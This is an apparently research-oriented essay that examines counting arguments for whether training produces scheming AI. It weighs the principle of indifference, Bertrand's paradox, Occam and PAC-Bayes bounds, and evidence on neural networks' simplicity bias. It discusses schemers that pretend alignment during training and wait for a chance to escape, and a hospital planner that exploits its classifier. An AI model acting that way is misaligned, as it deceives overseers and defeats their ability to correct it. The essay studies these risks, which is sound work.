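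The essay's authors objected to the whole setting, arguing that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption in favour of short programs and shouldn't count as indifference. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating the two values of each bit as equally likely. Both descriptions fit the same mathematics, so the choice between them matters less than whether the imaginary computer resembles a neural network. One of the authors was willing to accept that such a prior could favour scheming, and took this as a reason not to use it as a model of real machine learning. Hubinger accepted that real inductive biases involve more than simplicity, but considered the model a reasonable first approximation.

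The computer with the tape can also run for any length of time, while a network has a fixed number of layers. A schemer has to do the task and also reason about its training and its chances of escape. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal.

The two sides disagree less about the original mistake than their tone suggests. Hubinger agrees that counting functions never works. A draft of the essay also attributed the mistake to counting functions, because gradient descent adjusts weights and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. The published essay makes the broader claim that reasoning from indifference is wrong in general. An alignment researcher who drew on the draft wrote a memo arguing that the field rests partly on confused ideas, and worried that people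 were already taking policy proposals based on those ideas to Washington.

### The principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference, we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The principle gives the right answers for coins and dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. If we apply it to the angles at which a die might come to rest, we should expect dice to balance on their corners. If we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is false, and that without it we can't infer anything from the number of possible schemers about how likely training is to produce one.

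Carlsmith replied in the comments with an example. Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, it seems reasonable to give a "hefty" probability to a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that the week before, Bob could have chosen from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't see why that should change our minds much about the restaurant, or what better method we could use. On this view, it was sensible to worry about overfitting before anyone knew how networks behaved, and it is sensible to worry about scheming now.

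The story gives a fair reason not to rule out scheming, but it understates the evidence. Networks have generalised on many tasks, not just one. If Bob had passed over the most common option on a thousand outings, we would stop using counts to predict where he goes and try to work out what he likes.

Carlsmith's other reply addresses that problem. To get from "training avoids overfitting" to "training avoids schemers", one has to name a property that generalising networks have and that both overfitting networks and schemers lack. Behaving the same way in training and testing doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity may not qualify either, because some people expect schemers to have simple goals. Belrose and Pope suggest some other properties. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change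 a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. That is a claim about the inductive bias of real networks, and Carlsmith agrees that good evidence of this sort would matter far more than any count.

Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it is hard not to give each of them a probability of about one in a thousand. One of the essay's authors answered that a detective would do better to use what is known about murderers in general. Dividing the possibilities by person makes sense here because we care about convicting the right individual, but we have no similar reason to divide an AI's possible goals in any particular way.

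### Bertrand's paradox

A nineteenth-century puzzle shows how much can depend on the division. Draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to choose the chord:

- Choose its two ends at random. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord, the chord is longer than a side when its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
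- Choose a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point in the disc and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. That region has a quarter of the disc's area, so the probability is 1/4.

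Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely and so gives a different answer. The question has no answer until someone says how the chord is chosen.

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong applied the paradox to AI. To count goals, we first have to reduce complicated minds to points in a simpler space, and the choice of space can distort the proportions. The post compares this with the Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. It still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

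One reply is that the choice of space may not matter much. Bertrand's three answers differ, but none is as small as one in a million. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space unless someone built a preference for them into it. In a later discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, someone made a similar claim about priors, saying that most goals come out misaligned under every measure that seemed reasonable.

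The 2026 writer answered with an example from biology. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction might produce one with legs. Yet evolution has readily produced intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful to them. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that favours "don't kill us" the way evolution favoured legs, and we can't find out by counting the possibilities.

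A goal with a small share before training can also become the most likely result, because its chances depend on how it compares with the rivals that fit the same training data. In the illustration above, the addition program began with a probability of 2^−1,000, far less than one in a million, and 992 examples were enough to make it the overwhelming favourite. The commenter who appealed to reasonable measures made the stronger claim that, among the likely results with a low loss, the unwanted ones vastly outnumber the wanted ones. But the commenter gave no calculation, and a critic in the same discussion asked why the claim would not also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training.

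The critic also gave the example of a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be very confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. As with poetry, close is good enough for a coin. For the reply about reasonable priors to succeed, its defenders would have to show that the same prior lets networks learn addition and translation from a feasible amount of data, yet leaves the goals people want at a disadvantage after training. Hubinger tried to show this with his calculation, but it relies on lengths that nobody knows.

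### Whether a system has a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also attack a possible defence of the counting argument, which draws on the philosopher Michael Huemer. He holds that we may apply the principle of indifference to what is basic in an explanation, but not to what it explains. Someone who accepts this could defend the counting argument about scheming while rejecting the parody. If an AI contained a "goal slot", and a general planning ability pursued whatever was in the slot, then the goal would explain the behaviour, and we could be indifferent about goals without being indifferent about behaviour.

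Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's principle, and they deny that AIs are likely to have goal slots. A planner that could pursue any goal would have to keep much knowledge that its present task never uses, so training for a task should produce something more specialised. In their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people use the word "goal" to summarise the resulting behaviour.

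They give the example of a hospital planning system. A language model proposes plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system has an explicit inner objective, but it won't necessarily do whatever it takes to prevent lawsuits. If it chose from an enormous number of plans, it would probably find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Nothing in the classifier's training would make blackmailing the hospital's managers score especially well, so the system would have no particular reason to choose that plan.

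The example shows that an inner score need not turn a system into a mastermind. But it covers only one design, and it gives little reassurance that the system will do what its makers want, since a hospital that never operates is also a failure. Carlsmith replied in the comments that people do sometimes have goals in a stronger sense. Someone who buys a plane ticket to New York represents being in New York and how the ticket will help, and this explains the purchase. If future AIs plan in this way, their goals will explain their behaviour too. Another commenter made a similar point about a chess program. We could list its moves position by position, but "it is trying to win" is much shorter and also predicts its moves in positions that are not on the list.

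John Wentworth, the advocate of the natural abstraction hypothesis, thought the essay refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument. He believes there is a better version, in which networks develop general-purpose search for the same reason they learn addition instead of a table of sums, which is that one reusable procedure takes less space than many separate ones. He argued that training a whole network for a task would not rule this out, since evolution also shaped whole organisms and they turned out to be highly modular. He conceded that nobody understands search or inductive bias well enough to make this argument formal, and doubted that it applies to current kinds of network.

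The dispute over what goals are matters less to the main problem than either side's emphasis suggests. Belrose and Pope discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's pond, nearly all small black dots are flies, so natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at, and that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the frog is likely to meet. But if someone fills the pond with black pellets, the frog will either eat them or leave them alone, whether or not it has a goal. One commenter's human example is that evolution shaped people's desires in a world without contraception, and fertility in South Korea has fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

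## The case that naturalness can be measured in bits

The questioner in the 2023 exchange wanted a quantitative argument for why a target has to be natural. Learning theory provides one if we first choose a prior over functions. The prior probability P(f) then measures how natural a function f is, and a short formula converts P(f) into a number of training examples. A function with prior probability 2⁻ⁿ takes n bits to specify under that prior, so more natural targets take fewer bits.

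### The Occam bound

Suppose that m examples come independently from one source, and that whoever chose the prior had not seen them. Let δ be a small number, the risk we accept that the sample is misleading. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits all m examples satisfies

error(f) ≤ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / m,

where the error is the share of new examples from the same source that f gets wrong. Theorists call this the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, because under a prior that favours simple functions it gives those functions the strongest guarantee.

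The proof starts with a function whose error is above ε. It gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε, so its chance of fitting all m examples is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If we set ε for each function f to the right-hand side of the bound, e^(−εm) equals P(f) × δ, so a function whose error exceeds its bound has less than a P(f) × δ chance of fitting the data. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any such function fits is at most δ.

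The bound doesn't depend on the number of functions, so there can be infinitely many bad ones, as long as their prior probabilities sum to at most one. If the labels are correct, the target fits the data, so a learner that picks the most probable function that fits will pick one at least as probable as the target. The target's length in bits therefore limits the error of the function the learner picks.

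Take a million examples, an error of 1% and δ = 5%. The bound then requires

ln 1/P(f) ≤ 0.01 × 1,000,000 − ln 20 ≈ 9,997,

and dividing by ln 2 gives about 14,400 bits. In plain text, at eight bits per character, that is 1,800 characters, or roughly 300 words. Every further bit costs about 69 more examples.

These figures are enough for success, but a learner often needs less. If the shortest addition program takes 1,000 bits, as in the earlier illustration, the bound for 992 examples guarantees only that the error is below 70%. The network trained on 992 addition problems still generalised.

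A learner also needs a minimum number of labels. For a given set of inputs, m yes-or-no labels can form at most 2^m patterns, so they can separate at most 2^m targets. If the target could be any of 2^14,400 equally likely functions and the learner has 14,390 labels, its chance of identifying the right one is at most 1 in 1,024. Finding such a target for certain takes at least 14,400 labels, while a million labels for random inputs are enough to come within 1% of it. Much of the difference arises because random examples mostly repeat what the learner could already have worked out, as they did with the tennis rules.

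This quantifies how privileged a concept has to be. With a million labels, a target of 14,400 bits is natural enough. Up to 2^14,400 different targets could meet that standard, a number with more than 4,300 digits.

### What a network can store

An unstructured rule on 40 yes-or-no attributes takes a table of 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 1.1 trillion, with one bit for each possible input. For an error of 1%, the Occam bound requires about 69 times as many examples as there are inputs, so the bound is no help here.

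In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much GPT-style models can store by training them on random sequences of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model that makes them easier to compress must have memorised something about them. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one adjustable weight). Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

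At 3.6 bits per parameter, the table would fill a model of about 305 billion parameters, and one more attribute would double that. Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports up to 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, though this may be an underestimate. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for networks trained on random labels. At that capacity, the table would need about 1.4 trillion parameters.

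Storage is not an obstacle to learning a goal. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, two million times the 14,400 in the worked example, so it would run out of labels long before it ran out of space. Limited space may even help. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full, then began to replace those memories with patterns that apply more widely.

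### Targets that are regions

Developers seldom need one exact function. Many slightly different versions of a translator would satisfy its users, and the Occam bound charges for specifying one of them exactly. PAC-Bayes bounds remove this waste ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a learner that ends up with a probability distribution Q over functions and draws one from it whenever it has to answer. In place of ln 1/P(f), these bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

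KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln Q(f)/P(f) over functions drawn from Q,

which measures how far the learner has moved from its prior.

Suppose that a set of acceptable functions has a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the prior P, and that Q is P restricted to that set. Every function in the set is then 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable under Q as under P, so the divergence is 100 bits, even if each function has a prior probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Hubinger's calculation about scheming relies on the same effect. It can also help people who want an honest system. If many versions of honesty would be good enough, the number of bits depends on their combined probability rather than on the length of the most precise definition.

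Real training data contain errors, and trained models rarely fit everything. For a function that gets some examples wrong, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give the standard version of the bound:

average loss on new examples − average loss on the training data ≤ Δ × √((ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / 2m),

where Δ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 if we simply count mistakes. With a million examples and 14,400 bits, the guaranteed gap is about 7 percentage points instead of 1. Imperfect data make the guarantee much weaker, but the exchange between bits and examples remains.

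### Guessing and checking

The simplest learner that uses a prior draws functions from it at random and stops at the first one that fits all the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why this "guess-and-check" procedure can generalise. If the target has prior probability p, each guess fits the data with probability at least p, so the learner needs at most 1/p guesses on average and is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions. The number of examples needed to choose safely from a list grows with the logarithm of its length. Here that logarithm is log₂(1/p), the target's length in bits.

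| Length of the target in bits | Examples sufficient for 1% error (δ = 5%) | Expected number of guesses to hit the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 7,200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 70,000 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 14,400 | 1 million | 10^4,335 |

The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of bits, while the number of guesses needed doubles with every bit. A 100-bit target therefore takes little data to learn but is hopeless to find by guessing. This growth limits even small experiments. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein's test of guess-and-check on neural networks used at most 32 training examples because the computation required rises so quickly.

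Gradient descent trains networks that blind guessing would never produce in practice. But there is no general guarantee that it will find a function just because the function is short and fits the data.

### How much bias a task requires

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, turn the question round and ask how much the designer has to contribute once the training data are fixed. Their measure is

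required inductive bias = −log₂ (the share of the functions fitting the training data that also generalise).

In the message filter, 16 concepts fit the labels, one of which is the target. If all are equally likely, the designer has to supply log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. If the company only wants to catch half-truths and doesn't mind false alarms about innocent mistakes, 4 of the 16 concepts are acceptable, and the designer has to supply only log₂ (16/4) = 2 bits.

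For images, the number of bits a task requires depends on which functions are counted. Boopathy (2023) explained in a talk that if we include every function, even those that jump wildly between neighbouring points, practically any task requires infinitely many bits. The team therefore excluded functions that vary faster than the task could require. Even so, the number of coefficients needed to describe a function grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. The team estimated that the inputs vary in 14 independent ways for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 48 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

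The resulting requirements are about 10¹⁶ bits for MNIST, at least 10⁴¹ for ImageNet, and about 10¹⁴⁵ for Omniglot, where the learner has to recognise unfamiliar letters after seeing one example of each. These figures are approximate upper limits, and the team did not design the measure to be quantitatively precise.

Even a poor model supplies most of these bits. The team estimates that a linear classifier, which does poorly on ImageNet, contributes 2.06 × 10⁴¹ bits, 84% as many as the 2.46 × 10⁴¹ from the best model they list. Nearly all of the total comes from excluding functions that nobody would have considered.

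In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024), Boopathy, Yue and colleagues then estimated the share directly for two narrower sets of functions. One set contains smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs. The other contains the functions that a nine-layer neural network reaches from different random starting weights when it trains on the data.

| Task | Upper limit from 2023, in bits | Among smooth functions (2024) | Among trained neural networks (2024) |
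|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327 |
| Omniglot (new letters from one example) | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,926 |

The pendulum and Omniglot tasks differ somewhat between the two papers, and part of the drop comes from replacing an upper limit with a direct estimate. But the last two columns use the same method on the same tasks, and the requirement for MNIST still falls from 2,568 bits to 38 when trained networks replace smooth functions. This means that most of the information the designer had to supply for classifying digits was in the decision to use a neural network.

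The small numbers also need caution because they are extrapolated. A requirement of 38 bits means that about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the desired error. Nobody trained that many, so the team measured the errors of a sample, fitted a curve to them and extrapolated to the rare successes. The estimates are most useful for comparing tasks and sets of functions. The comparison supports the questioner's suspicion that we can learn very little from a count over all functions about what will be difficult for a particular learner.

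### Bounds for large language models

A compression method can also define a prior. If it encodes a trained model in K bits, we can assign the model a prior probability of about 2^−K and apply the Occam bound. A model that compresses well relative to the amount of training data must then generalise. For years, attempts to do this with large networks gave vacuous bounds, which are so weak that random guessing would satisfy them.

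Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), for models with up to about 800 million parameters. They treated each document as one example. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach requires extreme compression, which Finzi and colleagues say cripples the model's performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as a data point and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters.

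Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bounds for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They measure loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In a typical case, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each parameter stored in 3 bits, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, and the bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new text is about 1.8 nats per token. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats per token.

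A loss of 2 nats means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. The bound guarantees that on new text this number is at most about 45, out of 50,000 possible tokens. The guarantee is loose for a good model, but it covers everything the model has learned about predicting text, including much that nobody can define.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) improved the compression by encoding how a model was trained instead of its weights. The model generates candidates for its own training data, a stronger "teacher" model selects among them, and the code records only the selections. This record takes few bits when the two models nearly agree, because almost any candidate is then acceptable. Someone with the starting weights and this record can repeat the training and obtain the same model.

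For models trained at the 20-token ratio, this takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones compress to smaller sizes. The resulting bounds for billion-parameter models are tighter than those from storing each weight in 4 bits, even assuming that rounding the weights doesn't make the models worse. One limitation is that the code describes a model trained on the teacher's choices, and that model only approximates the teacher.

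At 1 bit per parameter, a model with a billion parameters is a target of about a billion bits, some 70,000 times longer than the 14,400 bits in the worked example. Ordinary training reaches it because each of the 20 billion tokens of text serves as the label for a prediction. So a target only needs to be short relative to the data available for learning it, and labels about honesty are far scarcer than text.

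However, a developer who wants to change an existing model can base the prior on what the model has already learned, so only the change takes bits to describe. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They train a teacher model without restrictions, then train a student to imitate it while changing only a few of the student's numbers, in the extreme case a single one.

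The students keep 84–97% of their teachers' performance, although the changes to their weights are on average about 15,000 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy exceeds the original model's by 9–51% and is within 6–11% of what the fine-tuned models actually reach. The tasks were mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and turning questions into database queries, and a program can check the answers to all of them.

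These results weaken the argument based on how hard honesty is to define. A change in behaviour that would take volumes to describe from scratch can take very few bits for a model that already has the relevant abilities. The results don't show whether honesty is such a change, because each task rewards a correct answer and none rewards a model for telling the truth when a lie would serve it better.

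### What the bounds leave out

The bound holds for any prior chosen in advance, so anyone can make honesty natural on paper by giving it a prior probability of one half. The bound would then be strong if training produced an honest system, but it would guarantee almost nothing about a system to which this prior gave almost no probability. To predict what training will produce, researchers have to measure the prior of the actual learner.

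The examples must also come from the same source as the cases that matter later. The Occam bound holds for the message filter that learned "contains a falsehood" only because the filter's source of examples never produced a half-truth. Zhu and colleagues can extend their guarantee to a new kind of input only with labelled examples of that kind. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, the number of bits drops out of the formula and the method becomes an ordinary test. With 10,000 such examples, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most about 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

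Even on familiar inputs, a model can have a low average loss and still fail where it matters most. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that learns by imitating human drivers. One model may have a lower average loss than another because it predicts ordinary driving slightly better, even though it responds much worse to rare hazards.

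In the earlier hypothetical case about deception, a system misjudges one plan in 10,000 and then searches a million plans. For the expected number of misjudged plans to be below one, the error rate must be below one in a million. For a 14,400-bit target, the Occam bound then requires about 10 billion labelled examples. This figure assumes that the plans are drawn at random from the same source as the examples, but a system that searches for plans to serve its aims may produce very different ones.

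The remaining gap is that a count of bits doesn't measure how hard a function is to find. A bound evaluates a function after somebody has found it, by any method. This lets Zhu and colleagues use an unrestricted teacher to do the searching and count only the bits in the student. Qiu and colleagues can calculate the length of their code with little more than twice the computation of ordinary training, but producing the code can take time that grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. Training a system to be honest requires doing the search, and gradient descent struggles to find some functions that have very short descriptions.

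### Has anyone measured honesty?

Nobody seems to have published a number of bits for honesty or any comparable goal, but a rough calculation shows what one might look like. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, a 2025 paper, applies PAC-Bayes bounds to the instructions people give a language model. An instruction of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, takes about 312 bits if all tokens are equally likely. For an error of 1%, the Occam bound requires about 22,000 examples. With a prior that favours sensible English and uses, say, 3 bits per token, 4,500 are enough.

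By this measure, "the model as it behaves when told never to deceive anyone" is a very natural function. But the guarantee applies only if the model, given that instruction, behaves honestly in all the examples and someone can verify that it does. Verifying this requires the trustworthy labels that Smith and Chughtai find lacking. If reviewers miss certain deceptions, the bound guarantees only that the model will keep satisfying similar reviewers.

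Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, looks at how much people's feedback can convey in the first place. People compress what they value into judgements and then express the judgements as ratings, so only a limited amount of information, C bits, gets through. Suppose there are M equally likely sets of values, and that acting on the wrong one always costs at least L. Then

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M).

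With 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of values and 50 bits of feedback, the average loss is at least 49% of L, whatever the learner does. Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome this limit. That follows if C covers everything the feedback will ever convey about those values. If each new judgement adds some information about the same values, C grows with the number of judgements and the minimum average loss falls. Cao gives no estimate of C or M for honesty.

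Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list honesty among the aims that developers still have to translate into criteria for training and evaluation. They propose replacing the single training objective with a large pool of specific requirements, each with its own test cases and passing score. Developers would train a model on some of the requirements and test it on others drawn at random from the same pool. They define a new quantity, "proxy complexity", as the number of requirements a learner must see before it does well on the rest.

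Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to compare a finished model's failures on the training requirements with its failures across the whole pool. They score each failure as the square of the model's shortfall from the passing score. To estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 test cases. For honesty, the pool would have to include half-truths, misleading silence and situations in which lying would be advantageous, each with a reliable way to score the answer. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend, and when success on some requirements will carry over to others.

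## Do neural networks favour simple functions?

The number of bits a target takes depends on the prior. A neural network's prior follows from how the network is built and how training adjusts its weights, and nobody specifies it directly. Real networks can learn, which would be impossible with a uniform prior, so their priors must be far from uniform. Researchers have learned a good deal about which functions networks favour, mostly by studying networks small enough to sample in huge numbers.

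### Networks that memorise random labels

One explanation would be that networks can't represent most of the bad functions. The tennis learner generalised from three days because it considered only 109 rules. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image-recognition networks are limited in a similar way. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result.

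| Network | Weights | New images correct after training on true labels | Random training labels memorised | New images correct after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

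Random guessing gets 10% right. The networks memorised almost all the random labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. They could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, but they did steadily worse on new images as the share of random labels rose.

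*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for the classical theory. If a network could represent only a limited set of functions, its performance on the training data would carry over to new data. No network can do well on new data when the labels are random, so such a network would have to do badly on the training data too. These networks fit the training data perfectly or almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table have.

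Regularisation, the standard set of techniques for discouraging overfitting, does not explain why networks generalise either. Penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped images raised the Inception network's accuracy from 86% to 89%, but the network generalised well without them.

This supports one premise of the counting argument. The network can represent the bad functions, and gradient descent finds them easily when fitting the labels requires them. If the same network generalises on true labels, it must favour some of the functions it can represent over others.

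### From weights to functions

Such a preference can exist before any training. Suppose the message filter's four weights are chosen at random between −1 and 1, and the intent signal is as clear as the falsehood signal. The filter then computes "intends to mislead" whenever m is positive and exceeds the combined size of the other three weights, which happens one time in 48. It computes "contains a falsehood, and is also long or intended to mislead" only one time in 192, because fewer settings balance the weights in the way this concept requires. It never computes 152 of the 256 concepts.

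Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did the same with a real but very small neural network. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The team drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

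If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be negligible. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a simple law:

P(function of rank r) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r),

where rank 1 is the most common function and 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. On this law, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws. Half of all draws produce one of the 2⁶⁴ most common functions, although these make up only one in 2⁶⁴ of the total. The probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10 billion can show only the first eight or so, and the rest is extrapolation.

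The common functions were simple. To measure complexity, the team wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated how much a standard type of compression algorithm could shorten it. The string for "always answer no" shrinks to almost nothing, while a random string doesn't shrink at all. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

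A general argument explains why common functions have to be simple. Suppose someone ranks the functions by how often random weights produce them, and gives the common ones short code words. An efficient code needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for the function f. Anyone who knows the network's design can reconstruct the code, so the design and the code word together describe f completely. The shortest description of f, with length K(f), can't be longer than that, apart from a constant c that covers the design. Rearranging gives

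P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Nobody can compute K exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use the compressed length instead. They write the bound as 2^(−aK(f) + b), where a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function that random weights often produce must be simple, but a simple function can still be rare. A network that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would also satisfy the bound, so the evidence for a bias comes from the sampling and not from the bound.

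For larger networks, the team estimated how likely random weights were to give the correct labels for all 10,000 images in a training set, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. This fits the random-label experiment. Networks can represent both functions that generalise and functions that only memorise, but random weights are far more likely to produce functions that generalise.

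They used this prior in a PAC-Bayes bound, which guaranteed an error below 13.4% for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, barely better than a coin flip, and the actual error was 32%. Both bounds assume that gradient descent samples roughly at random from the weight settings that fit the data.

### Weakening the preference

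The sampling results don't show whether the preference for simplicity makes networks generalise or merely accompanies some other cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by weakening the preference. In networks whose units use a particular S-shaped activation function, a wider spread of starting weights pushes the network towards a chaotic regime, where random weights produce complex functions more often.

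They again used networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, this time with ten layers. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training combinations perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with a spread of 1 generalised much better than networks with a spread of 8. The difference narrowed as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

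The weakened networks still had a strong preference for simplicity. By the team's estimate, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then together they have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

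When α is 1, the two effects cancel, and random weights give functions of every complexity about equally often. When α is 0.9, functions of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of 20 bits. The networks with a spread of 1 behaved roughly as if α were 1.

The same cancellation appeared in Hubinger's calculation, where a computer read a random program from a tape. Hubinger disagreed with the essay about whether such a computer resembles a neural network. Small networks do resemble it, at least in this respect. This favours Hubinger's way of counting over counting functions, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how many bits an honest or a deceptive objective takes.

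A preference for simplicity can also make a network learn the wrong function. With a spread of 1, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target. As the number of training examples grew, the complexity of the learned functions concentrated around that of the target. But more examples help only if they distinguish the target from simpler alternatives, as half-truths would for the message filter.

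Changing the spread of the starting weights also changes how training proceeds, so this experiment alone can't show that the prior is responsible. The team therefore tried to predict the results of training without doing any. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity, estimated from random weights, by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit m random examples:

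P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − error)^m.

The predictions matched the main features of what training produced, for several targets and training set sizes and for both spreads. The team couldn't make such predictions for images, but a wider spread again led to more mistakes there, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

### Architecture or gradient descent

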